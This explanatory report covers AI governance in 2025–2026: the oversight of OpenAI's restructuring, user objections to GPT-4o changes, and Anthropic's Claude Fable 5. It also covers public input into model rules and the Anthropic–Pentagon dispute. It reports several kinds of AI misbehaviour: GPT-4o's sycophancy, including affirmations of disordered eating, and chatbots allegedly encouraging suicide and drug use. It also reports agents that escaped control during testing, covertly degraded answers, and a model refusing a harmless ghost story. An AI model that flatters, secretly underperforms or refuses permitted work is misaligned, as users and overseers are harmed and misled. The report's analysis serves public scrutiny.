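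Nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so mostly the same people would make and receive that demand. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only the nonprofit. On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, and put him on the committee. Two of its 11 directors now serve only the nonprofit. Christiano understands the technical questions better than almost any other director could, but he also advises CAISI, which tests OpenAI's models. He will recuse himself at CAISI from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations, so CAISI loses some of his expertise.

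### The attorneys general in 2026

Under the agreement, senior PBC staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and OpenAI must give the office timely information about its operations. Nobody has disclosed what these meetings covered. The PBC must also report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and had not published a report by September 2026.

Bonta's main action against OpenAI was the lawsuit he filed in November after the Hugging Face attack. The complaint's caption lists laws he could use against any developer, not the charity law behind the agreement. He named both the PBC and the Foundation as defendants, seeking to hold the charity responsible along with the company it is meant to supervise.

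The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The California Attorney General's Office also says the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, calls this an accusation of stonewalling. If the accusation is accurate, a year of promised meetings did not give the state a clear view of what was happening inside OpenAI.

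Jennings said after the settlement that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". In September, Not For Private Gain reviewed both agreements and mentioned no enforcement action under them by either attorney general. It rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on the concession it considers most important, putting the mission first in safety decisions. This is a campaign group's judgement based on public information, but Bonta and Jennings could check it by asking for the committee's records.

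OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public, perhaps in 2027, will further test the agreement. The nonprofit's control depends on a special class of stock, which its board may choose to give up. The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, and he can hire experts at its expense to study the deal. The agreement does not let him forbid the change of control, so he would have three weeks to persuade the directors or prepare a lawsuit.

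## Users' objections to changes in GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5

The attorneys general could hold up OpenAI's restructuring, but its users have no comparable power. They can complain, leave or, if a product injures them, sue. Complaints helped reverse two of OpenAI's decisions about GPT-4o in 2025 and part of Anthropic's plan for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Lawsuits by people who say ChatGPT harmed them or contributed to a relative's death have moved far more slowly.

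### The flattering update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. A user complained in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* that ChatGPT was calling people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. Other replies were dangerous. In a test described in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

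By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o.

OpenAI's fullest explanation is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In the later stages of training, a model writes answers, OpenAI scores them using several "reward signals", and the model becomes more likely to write answers that score well. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

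Before OpenAI released the update, the results of its automated tests were generally good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users, although sycophancy could appear with any user. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The only doubts came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

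User feedback therefore helped cause the fault and get it past review, and then helped expose it. Unlike a thumbs-up, which records whether somebody enjoyed one reply, a written complaint can describe a pattern across many replies, and other people can check it against their own conversations.

OpenAI had expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. One forum user asked for a simple change log and the chance to defer or decline updates. The company promised to announce even subtle changes and their known limitations, to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model early. It did not promise a way to decline an update.

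### GPT-4o's return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. It restored the model for paying subscribers after users objected strongly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some users had become attached to GPT-4o, which was known for the same eagerness to please that had caused problems in April.

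OpenAI (2026) says it acted on feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", who pay for ChatGPT. These users wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI says their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now choose a friendlier style or adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure may understate demand if it includes people on the free plan, most of whom could not choose GPT-4o after August 2025. Even 0.1% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in April 2025 would be half a million people.

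This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, although software developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface. GPT-5.1, one of the two models shaped by the subscribers' feedback, followed on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI treats business and education customers somewhat better. Under its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, they can keep some older models for a limited period while they adapt.

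### The lawsuits

In the month OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, a California couple sued the company over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam Raine. They called his death the predictable result of deliberate design choices, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that they argued OpenAI could have identified and stopped the dangerous conversations, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material.

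Other lawsuits followed. Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026) describes a suit by the parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose. They say GPT-4o acted as his "drug coach". Carroll's *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (2026) reports that a disabled man with bipolar disorder alleges ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide.

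Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 such cases in early 2026. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 by 1 December, all before Judge Ethan Schulman.

The families' case against OpenAI depends largely on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. A company can be liable for injuries caused by its defective product even if it was careful. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, in which case the families would generally have to prove that OpenAI was careless. The families reply that OpenAI chose to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that this choice is a design defect. OpenAI might also argue that the US Constitution protects the model's answers as speech.

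Whichever rule applies, the families have to show that the conversations contributed to the harm. Chat records can establish what ChatGPT wrote to a distressed person, but not what that person would have done without it.

State governments are also suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June, and eight attorneys general followed in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight accuse OpenAI of telling parents and the public that its products were safe when they were not. They cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged.

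Complaints continued after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer, is suing over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. The family says that Mathias began to express suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March 2026, six weeks after the removal, and that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone.

### Whose voice OpenAI heard

The people who wanted GPT-4o back and the people suing over it may both be describing it accurately, because a warm, agreeable model can help one person write a novel and strengthen another person's delusion.

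Subscribers who objected to the changes had a better chance of being heard than people harmed by a chatbot. The subscribers knew at once what they had lost, could complain publicly and could cancel their payments. A user whose delusion a chatbot supports may be one of its most satisfied users, and users who have died cannot give feedback. The relatives of those who died often learn about the conversations later, from a phone or computer, and then need a lawyer.

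OpenAI's retirement notice reflects this difference. It describes the subscribers' wishes at length but does not mention the lawsuits or any complaints of harm. A company facing trial has legal reasons to avoid the subject in a product announcement, so the omission does not prove that OpenAI ignored the families. The notice also mentions a system to estimate which users are under 18. This could address some of the families' concerns, but OpenAI presents it as part of a plan for an adult version of ChatGPT.

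OpenAI responded to whichever users complained rather than holding an organised public consultation. Nothing in that process required it to find out how many users liked GPT-4o and how many the model had harmed, or to decide how to weigh the two groups against each other.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. One passage stated that the model would give weakened help with "frontier LLM development", such as building infrastructure to train large models or designing AI chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording, which said that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

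When a request triggered Fable 5's limits on cybersecurity or biology, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. Under the limits on AI development, Fable 5 would still reply, but Anthropic would reduce the quality of the answer by altering the user's request, adjusting the model's internal activity as it worked, or using a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

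Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up rival developers whose models might be equally dangerous but less well protected. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but the ban would not stop the customers most willing to break it.

Critics objected to the secrecy of Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5 and questioned its motive. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned AI". He thought Anthropic was protecting its market position and asked why it had not used a visible safeguard, as it did for biology. Goldman (2026) quotes several other critics in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the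 claim that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else.

The 0.03% estimate does not resolve these objections. Customers could not check it because nobody could see when the limits applied. A researcher who received a poor answer also could not tell whether the model had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had weakened it. That doubt could affect many more people than the limits did. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, complained that the policy would impede work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. This seems exaggerated for these particular limits, which targeted the development of large language models.

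About a day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) gives the company's explanation for hiding them. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so the safeguard must be robust. That takes time, and the company wanted to release the model quickly. It said an invisible safeguard can also be narrower and block fewer harmless requests.

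This is a real technical trade-off, but Anthropic had accepted the risk of users probing its safeguards on hacking and biological weapons, where a successful evasion could be more dangerous. It could have done the same here from the start. Opus 4.8 now answers the flagged requests and users see a notice each time, though Anthropic warned that harmless requests might trigger it more often.

The critics got Anthropic to make the restriction visible to users, but not to remove it. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop it entirely, and Howard's complaint about unequal power applies equally to a visible restriction. Lambert welcomed the change but said it did not fully repair the broken trust.

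### What a system card can tell users

Without the card, users would probably never have learned of the limits. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing them. The reaction could make another company less willing to disclose such a policy, but a company caught hiding one would face a worse reaction.

Most customers will not read a 319-page card, and in practice a few specialists read it and alerted everyone else. Goldman describes the passage in the card as buried, although it was in a short section on new safeguards in the introduction. The larger problem was the launch announcement, which more customers were likely to read. The passage Lambert quotes from the announcement describes the visible limits and includes a promise to inform users whenever they apply.

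Anthropic also changed its *System Card* (2026) after publishing it. On 11 June, the day before the US export order took Fable 5 offline, the company replaced the original passage with one that describes the visible safeguards. A change log at the front records the replacement, but readers have to find the original wording in posts by people like Willison. According to the log, the summary also wrongly rated one kind of risk "low" instead of "very low" until 25 June.

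Some of the card's contents matter much more to ordinary users than the limits on AI development do. According to its summary, the model had become worse in some respects at responding to people who discuss suicide and self-harm. Anthropic says it largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service. A company that builds a counselling app on the model writes its own prompt, so its users may not have the same protection unless the company reads the card and acts on it.

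Anthropic had also interviewed its models about the hidden limits during development. It reports that Mythos 5 raised concerns and that the company resolved the main ones before launch. Customers first heard about the limits on release day.

### Complaining, leaving and suing

How users found out about a change affected what they could do about it.

| Change | How users learned of it | Users' main options | Result |
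|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | They noticed strange replies | Complain or stop using ChatGPT | OpenAI restored the earlier version within days |
| GPT-4o's removal, August 2025 | The model disappeared from ChatGPT | Complain or cancel a subscription | OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers |
| GPT-4o's retirement, February 2026 | OpenAI gave 15 days' notice | Complain, switch models or leave | The retirement went ahead |
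| Fable 5's hidden limits, June 2026 | Specialists publicised a passage in the system card | Complain or use another model | Anthropic made the limits visible but kept them |

Complaints worked best when the company could easily give way. OpenAI still had the earlier version of GPT-4o, and Anthropic already had a visible safeguard that it could adapt. It also helped that Fable 5's critics were well-known researchers and policy experts whom other customers listened to, an audience that a teenager or a person in a mental health crisis doesn't have.

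Users can put pressure on a company by leaving only if enough of them do so, and they need an alternative to switch to. A programmer unhappy with Fable 5 could switch to a competitor's model, but someone attached to GPT-4o could not get it from another company because only OpenAI controlled it.

A lawsuit is the only one of these options that obliges the company to answer. A court can award damages and may order a company to produce internal documents, which would help show what OpenAI knew about the risks. But courts usually act after an injury and may take years. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

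### Harms that users' complaints miss

In August 2025, a ChatGPT user killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her heirs sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that the chatbot intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at her (Fortune, 2025). Because Adams was not the user, she had no subscription to cancel or conversation to rate.

The families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 are in a similar position. They say OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports that the case has since grown to 37 claims. Users might well object if a company reported more of their conversations to the police, so a developer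 that listened only to its customers could give too little weight to the safety of everyone else.

Slow harms are also easy to miss. In an April 2025 statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The GPT-4o update was so extreme that people noticed within days, but a slightly too agreeable model might please its users in every conversation while making some of them more isolated or more certain of a false belief over several months. To detect that, researchers would have to follow the same people for a long time and compare them with others who used a different model or none.

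Users also cannot report faults they do not notice. Fable 5's hidden limits are the clearest example, but the same applies to any plausible wrong answer on a subject the user does not know well. Even thousands of reports would probably not reveal the limits, because they affect so few requests and their effects look like ordinary mistakes. Finding them would take outside testers who could run the same tasks with and without this safeguard, which requires the developer's cooperation.

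### What to tell users about a model change

A user does not need a 319-page document, but does need a short notice in the product itself that covers five things:

- **What changed and when.** Each version should have a name or date, so that people can connect a new problem with an update.
- **What the model now does differently.** This includes known faults and who is most at risk from them, in ordinary language.
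- **When a limit applies.** The user should know if the company has deliberately weakened an answer or passed the request to another model.
- **What happens to the old version.** People need a retirement date and enough time to move their work.
- **Where to report a problem.** The company should later say what it found and what it did.

The developer could still keep a safeguard's exact triggers secret. A person trying to get around the limit can learn something from a notice that Opus 4.8 has answered a question about AI development, but Anthropic now accepts that drawback.

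Advance notice also has limits. OpenAI could not have warned people about sycophancy in April 2025, because its tests had not found it. It could have told them that it had begun training the model on their thumbs-up ratings, and a careful reader might have guessed that this would make the model flatter users. Letting people decline updates, as the forum user suggested, would be reasonable for a change of style but not for a safety fix, because some people who enjoyed the flattering version would have kept it.

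For a child's account, the developer needs to send the notice to a parent as well as the child. Charbel Habib said his family had felt that Mathias was "totally safe" with ChatGPT, which he had started using for schoolwork. A message inside the app would have gone to Mathias, who was 15.

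## Asking the public to help write a model's rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes asked selected groups of people how a model should behave. In 2023 about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules that Anthropic used to train an experimental model. In 2025 OpenAI changed some of its rules after comparing them with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. The companies made the final decisions about the rules and did not ask participants whether to release a model.

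### The rulebooks and the people they affect

Anthropic's rulebook for Claude is called *Claude's Constitution*. Anthropic says it directly shapes the model's behaviour through training and is the final authority on how the company wants Claude to act. It covers the general-access models, and some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, was first published in 2024. It ranks OpenAI's "platform" rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on the model, then requests from users.

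Customers who dislike these rules can at least switch to another company's model, but the rules also affect people who aren't customers. For example, the Model Spec determines what kinds of persuasion ChatGPT will write, and a voter who receives a political message written by ChatGPT may never have used it. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Collective Constitutional AI* that people harmed by a technology are well placed to recognise the harm.

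### How 1,002 Americans wrote a constitution

Huang's group ran the 2023 experiment for Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match them by race. The researchers accepted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it, because people in earlier trials had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. The sample therefore represented only people who already followed the subject. In March 2023, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT.

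Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants had to vote on at least 30 before adding their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements it judged to be duplicates, nonsense, hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275.

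Polis sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, one nearly twice as large as the other. To score a statement, the researchers multiplied the share of group A that agreed with it by the share of group B that agreed:

score = P(agree | A) × P(agree | B)

If everyone in the larger group but only half of the smaller group supported a statement, it would score 0.5, even though more than 80% of all participants were in favour. The researchers kept statements that scored about 0.723 or higher, so they would have excluded it.

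They chose that cut-off because it produced 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, and a document of similar length was less likely to cause trouble in training.

Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as 75 instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Anthropic's training method, a grader model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that fits an instruction better. The main model learns from many such choices which kind of answer to give.

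About half of the ideas in the public constitution matched Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on helping people with disabilities, and wrote more rules about what the model should do than about what it should avoid.

### Measured results

The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, then compared both with Claude Instant 1.2, a model Anthropic already sold.

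| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating (Claude Instant = 0) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating (Claude Instant = 0) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The model trained on the public's rules was no less capable than the one trained on Anthropic's constitution. People who talked to both rated the Anthropic version 22 points higher for harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 53% of comparisons. This gap deserves little weight, because Huang and colleagues call it only just statistically significant and label the score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another.

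The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, especially disability and physical appearance. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's 2023 account of the work, describes the overall difference as clear but small. Both models gave political opinions closer to those of liberals than those of conservatives, and the public's rules did not measurably change that balance.

None of these tests measured whether the models obeyed their constitutions. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such a model follows a particular principle. Anthropic thinks using the same training prompts for both models was probably a mistake, since few of the prompts may have been relevant to some of the public's rules. The rules might have had more effect with better prompts.

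### From a vote to a refused ghost story

Participants disagreed over whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, or personal liberty ahead of collective welfare. The researchers had written a statement for each position as an opening example. Neither statement won enough support across the two groups to become a rule, so the model received no instruction on how to choose between the two positions.

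A less obviously political rule, "Choose the response that is least scary", was included. The statement behind it must have had the support of at least 72% of each group to reach the cut-off. The researchers later asked both models for a very scary story about death. The model with Anthropic's constitution began a story about a girl who hears a noise while home alone. The public model apologised and declined, saying it was not comfortable with graphic depictions of death or violence, although the researchers had not asked for anything graphic.

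The voters probably did not want this. Some may have been thinking of a menacing machine when they agreed that AI should not be scary. Huang and colleagues concede that they could have shown participants examples of model behaviour to help them understand what an abstract rule would do. The public constitution also included instructions to be creative and as helpful as possible, which would favour writing the story. Participants never voted on which rule should take priority in a conflict, and the researchers left that to the model. This is a single example, from prompts that the researchers designed to bring out differences.

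### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) avoided some of this ambiguity by asking about specific answers. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI wrote the prompts and did not ask participants to read the Model Spec.

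OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec. The model's rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Some of that agreement may have come from the model's earlier training on human preference data rather than from the Spec, which makes the result weaker support for the Spec. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

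Researchers and an AI system turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, which OpenAI reviewed internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) quotes one amendment that OpenAI adopted. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content". The new text allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience", including content about a particular politician or party, as long as it does not exploit the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them.

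OpenAI did not adopt two other popular requests, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI thought the risk of mass political targeting was too great. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed pending more research and product work. Both requests concerned platform rules, according to the outline in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Nobody outside OpenAI can override these rules, and OpenAI says public input is less likely to change rules at this level.

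In January 2026, OpenAI published a follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). It used about 15,000 criteria, written or rated by people, that describe what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain. The researchers tested the criteria on 982 people, some of whom had not taken part before. When two answers scored differently on the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On average, the GPT-5 models that the researchers scored met more than half of the main criteria. The researchers offer the data as a research tool and stress that the criteria do not represent OpenAI's views.

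### The Anthropic Public Record

Anthropic's next large exercise was a survey with many more participants, but Anthropic did not ask them to write rules. In November and December 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online about their hopes and fears for AI, its use at work, and how companies and governments should handle it. Anthropic (2026) published the results in June as the first from its Public Record.

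Job losses worried 64% of respondents, more than any other harm on the list, and 71% said the government should have a role in developing and regulating AI. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. By comparison, 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts.

The survey also gives a reason to ask people who are not customers. Among those who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who never used it. A company that listened only to its regular users would underestimate public concern about jobs. Anthropic's March 2026 study of nearly 81,000 Claude users has this limitation.

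Anthropic reports no change to Claude's constitution as a result of the Public Record. It mentions its proposals for mandatory independent testing and government power to block dangerous releases, but describes them only as relevant to the findings. On the page for its *Societal Impacts* research team, the company says more generally that it uses what it learns to change Claude's behaviour.

### Who sets the questions

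Austin argues that any legitimate way of governing AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. The 2023 experiment did best on transparency. Anthropic and its partner published the votes, the code and a list of their judgement calls, so critics can see where the researchers influenced the result.

One of those decisions was to remove the statement "The AI should report illegal activity", on the grounds that the model had no means of doing so, and participants never got to vote on it. That was a reasonable technical objection in 2023, but whether a company should tell the police about a dangerous user is now central to the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

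OpenAI had even more control over the agenda, because it chose both the prompts and the answers. Participants could add their own comments and criteria, but could not raise a subject that the prompts left out. OpenAI also did not check with them whether its proposed amendments were what they had meant.

Defenders can reply that somebody has to choose the questions and that a vote on an entire long rulebook would be unworkable. Huang and colleagues point out that every participant had the same chance to propose and vote, and they cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that people may accept rules they disagree with if the process was fair. This is a good defence of how they treated participants, but it doesn't cover people who were never eligible to take part.

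### How minorities fare

The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the 2023 process was a kind of majority rule. That is only partly right, because the scoring method gave the smaller opinion group a strong influence on the result. But Polis found only two groups, and a minority of 3% or 4% would have been absorbed into one of them. The researchers also chose not to analyse the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy, so the published analysis does not show whether, for example, older or poorer participants disagreed with the result.

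The constitution that Americans wrote did less than Anthropic's own to protect people who had no say in writing it. Anthropic's had four rules against offending people from non-Western or less wealthy societies. The American one had no such rule, although it did ask the model to accept people of all races and religions. A company that sells a model worldwide could not fairly use the American constitution everywhere.

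OpenAI recruited internationally but faced the same problem when it condensed people's views. One prompt in Hitzig and colleagues' data is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to include Islamic context, while others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Neither preference is in the condensed list. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this list often reflects the dominant views among their participants, and they also published the full list so that others can see the disagreements.

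Huang and colleagues found that most statements divided participants very little, perhaps less than they had expected. They see this as a sign that public input could transcend partisan divisions. The finding is encouraging for rules about honesty and politeness, but any process that discards whatever people disagree about will produce a document that looks like consensus.

### Whether the result binds the company

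The 2023 participants had reason to expect real influence, because their instructions said that the researchers would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior" and that voters would play a part in decisions at a leading AI laboratory. The researchers trained an experimental model on the rules, but Claude continued to use a constitution that Anthropic's employees had compiled. In March 2024 Anthropic said it had added one principle from the experiment, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

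Anthropic replaced Claude's whole constitution in January 2026. The company credits many people inside and outside Anthropic, and several Claude models, with contributing to the new version. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says that the text explains what the company intends and why. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that such a document shapes the product that consumers see but does not constrain the company that wrote it. Anthropic could still amend the constitution at any time, even if the public had written all of it.

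In all these exercises, therefore, the public is consulted but has no veto. OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political messages is the best argument for keeping it that way. Participants judged one answer at a time, and a persuasive message to one voter may look harmless. OpenAI had to consider the effect of a campaign sending a different message to each of ten million voters. A binding vote could have removed a safeguard that protects people who took no part in it.

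That argument justifies overruling the public for a stated reason, which OpenAI gave, but not leaving the company as the only judge of its reasons. An independent panel could review each refusal, or the company could put its objection back to the participants and ask whether they still wanted the change. Companies would also need to repeat the exercise. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that many of the research teams the company funded found that public opinion changed frequently, even from day to day.

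Defenders also point out that companies' earlier training relied more heavily on the unexplained choices of paid workers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* says written principles make a model's values easier for the public to understand and debate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly says that a published rulebook gives more people "something concrete to examine, question, and improve". Publication does have these benefits, but a company can publish its rules without consulting the public.

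### Why companies rarely ask about releases

Huang and colleagues warn that their method does not cover decisions about how a company is run, and that it could do harm by distracting people from those decisions. Whether to release a model is a harder question to put to the public than a rule about politeness. Voters would need to know what the model can do, including results from hacking or biological weapons tests, and those results could help an attacker. Consulting voters would also take time.

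Companies also have a commercial reason not to ask the public whether to release a model. Anthropic can accept almost any answer about how friendly Claude should be, but a vote against a release could cost it months of revenue. The public might well vote that way, since Austin cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place.

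Dario Amodei has conceded that "no one" elected him, but *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he does not think voters should decide AI's future. Heads of drug companies are also unelected, but their companies need a regulator's approval before they can sell a new medicine, and voters choose the politicians who write the regulator's rules.

Citizens' assemblies might avoid some of the practical problems. In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) discusses them with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. An assembly is usually a group of people chosen by lot who hear from experts and debate a question before voting. Its members could decide in advance how large a risk of a serious cyberattack would justify delaying a release, and independent testers could then determine whether a particular model exceeded that level. The members would not have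 to judge each new model or see secret test results.

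## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use

The US military can penalize a supplier far more severely than an ordinary customer can. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and declaring the company a "supply chain risk". A federal court in California has since ruled those measures unlawful, but one in Washington has upheld a second designation made under a different law.

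### The terms in dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The fullest public account of their dispute with Anthropic is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies mostly on undisputed facts. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

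These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

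Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, and so too dangerous to rely on, or perhaps treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

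Amodei refused publicly two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but said the company could not "in good conscience" grant the access the Pentagon wanted.

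### The supply chain designation

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

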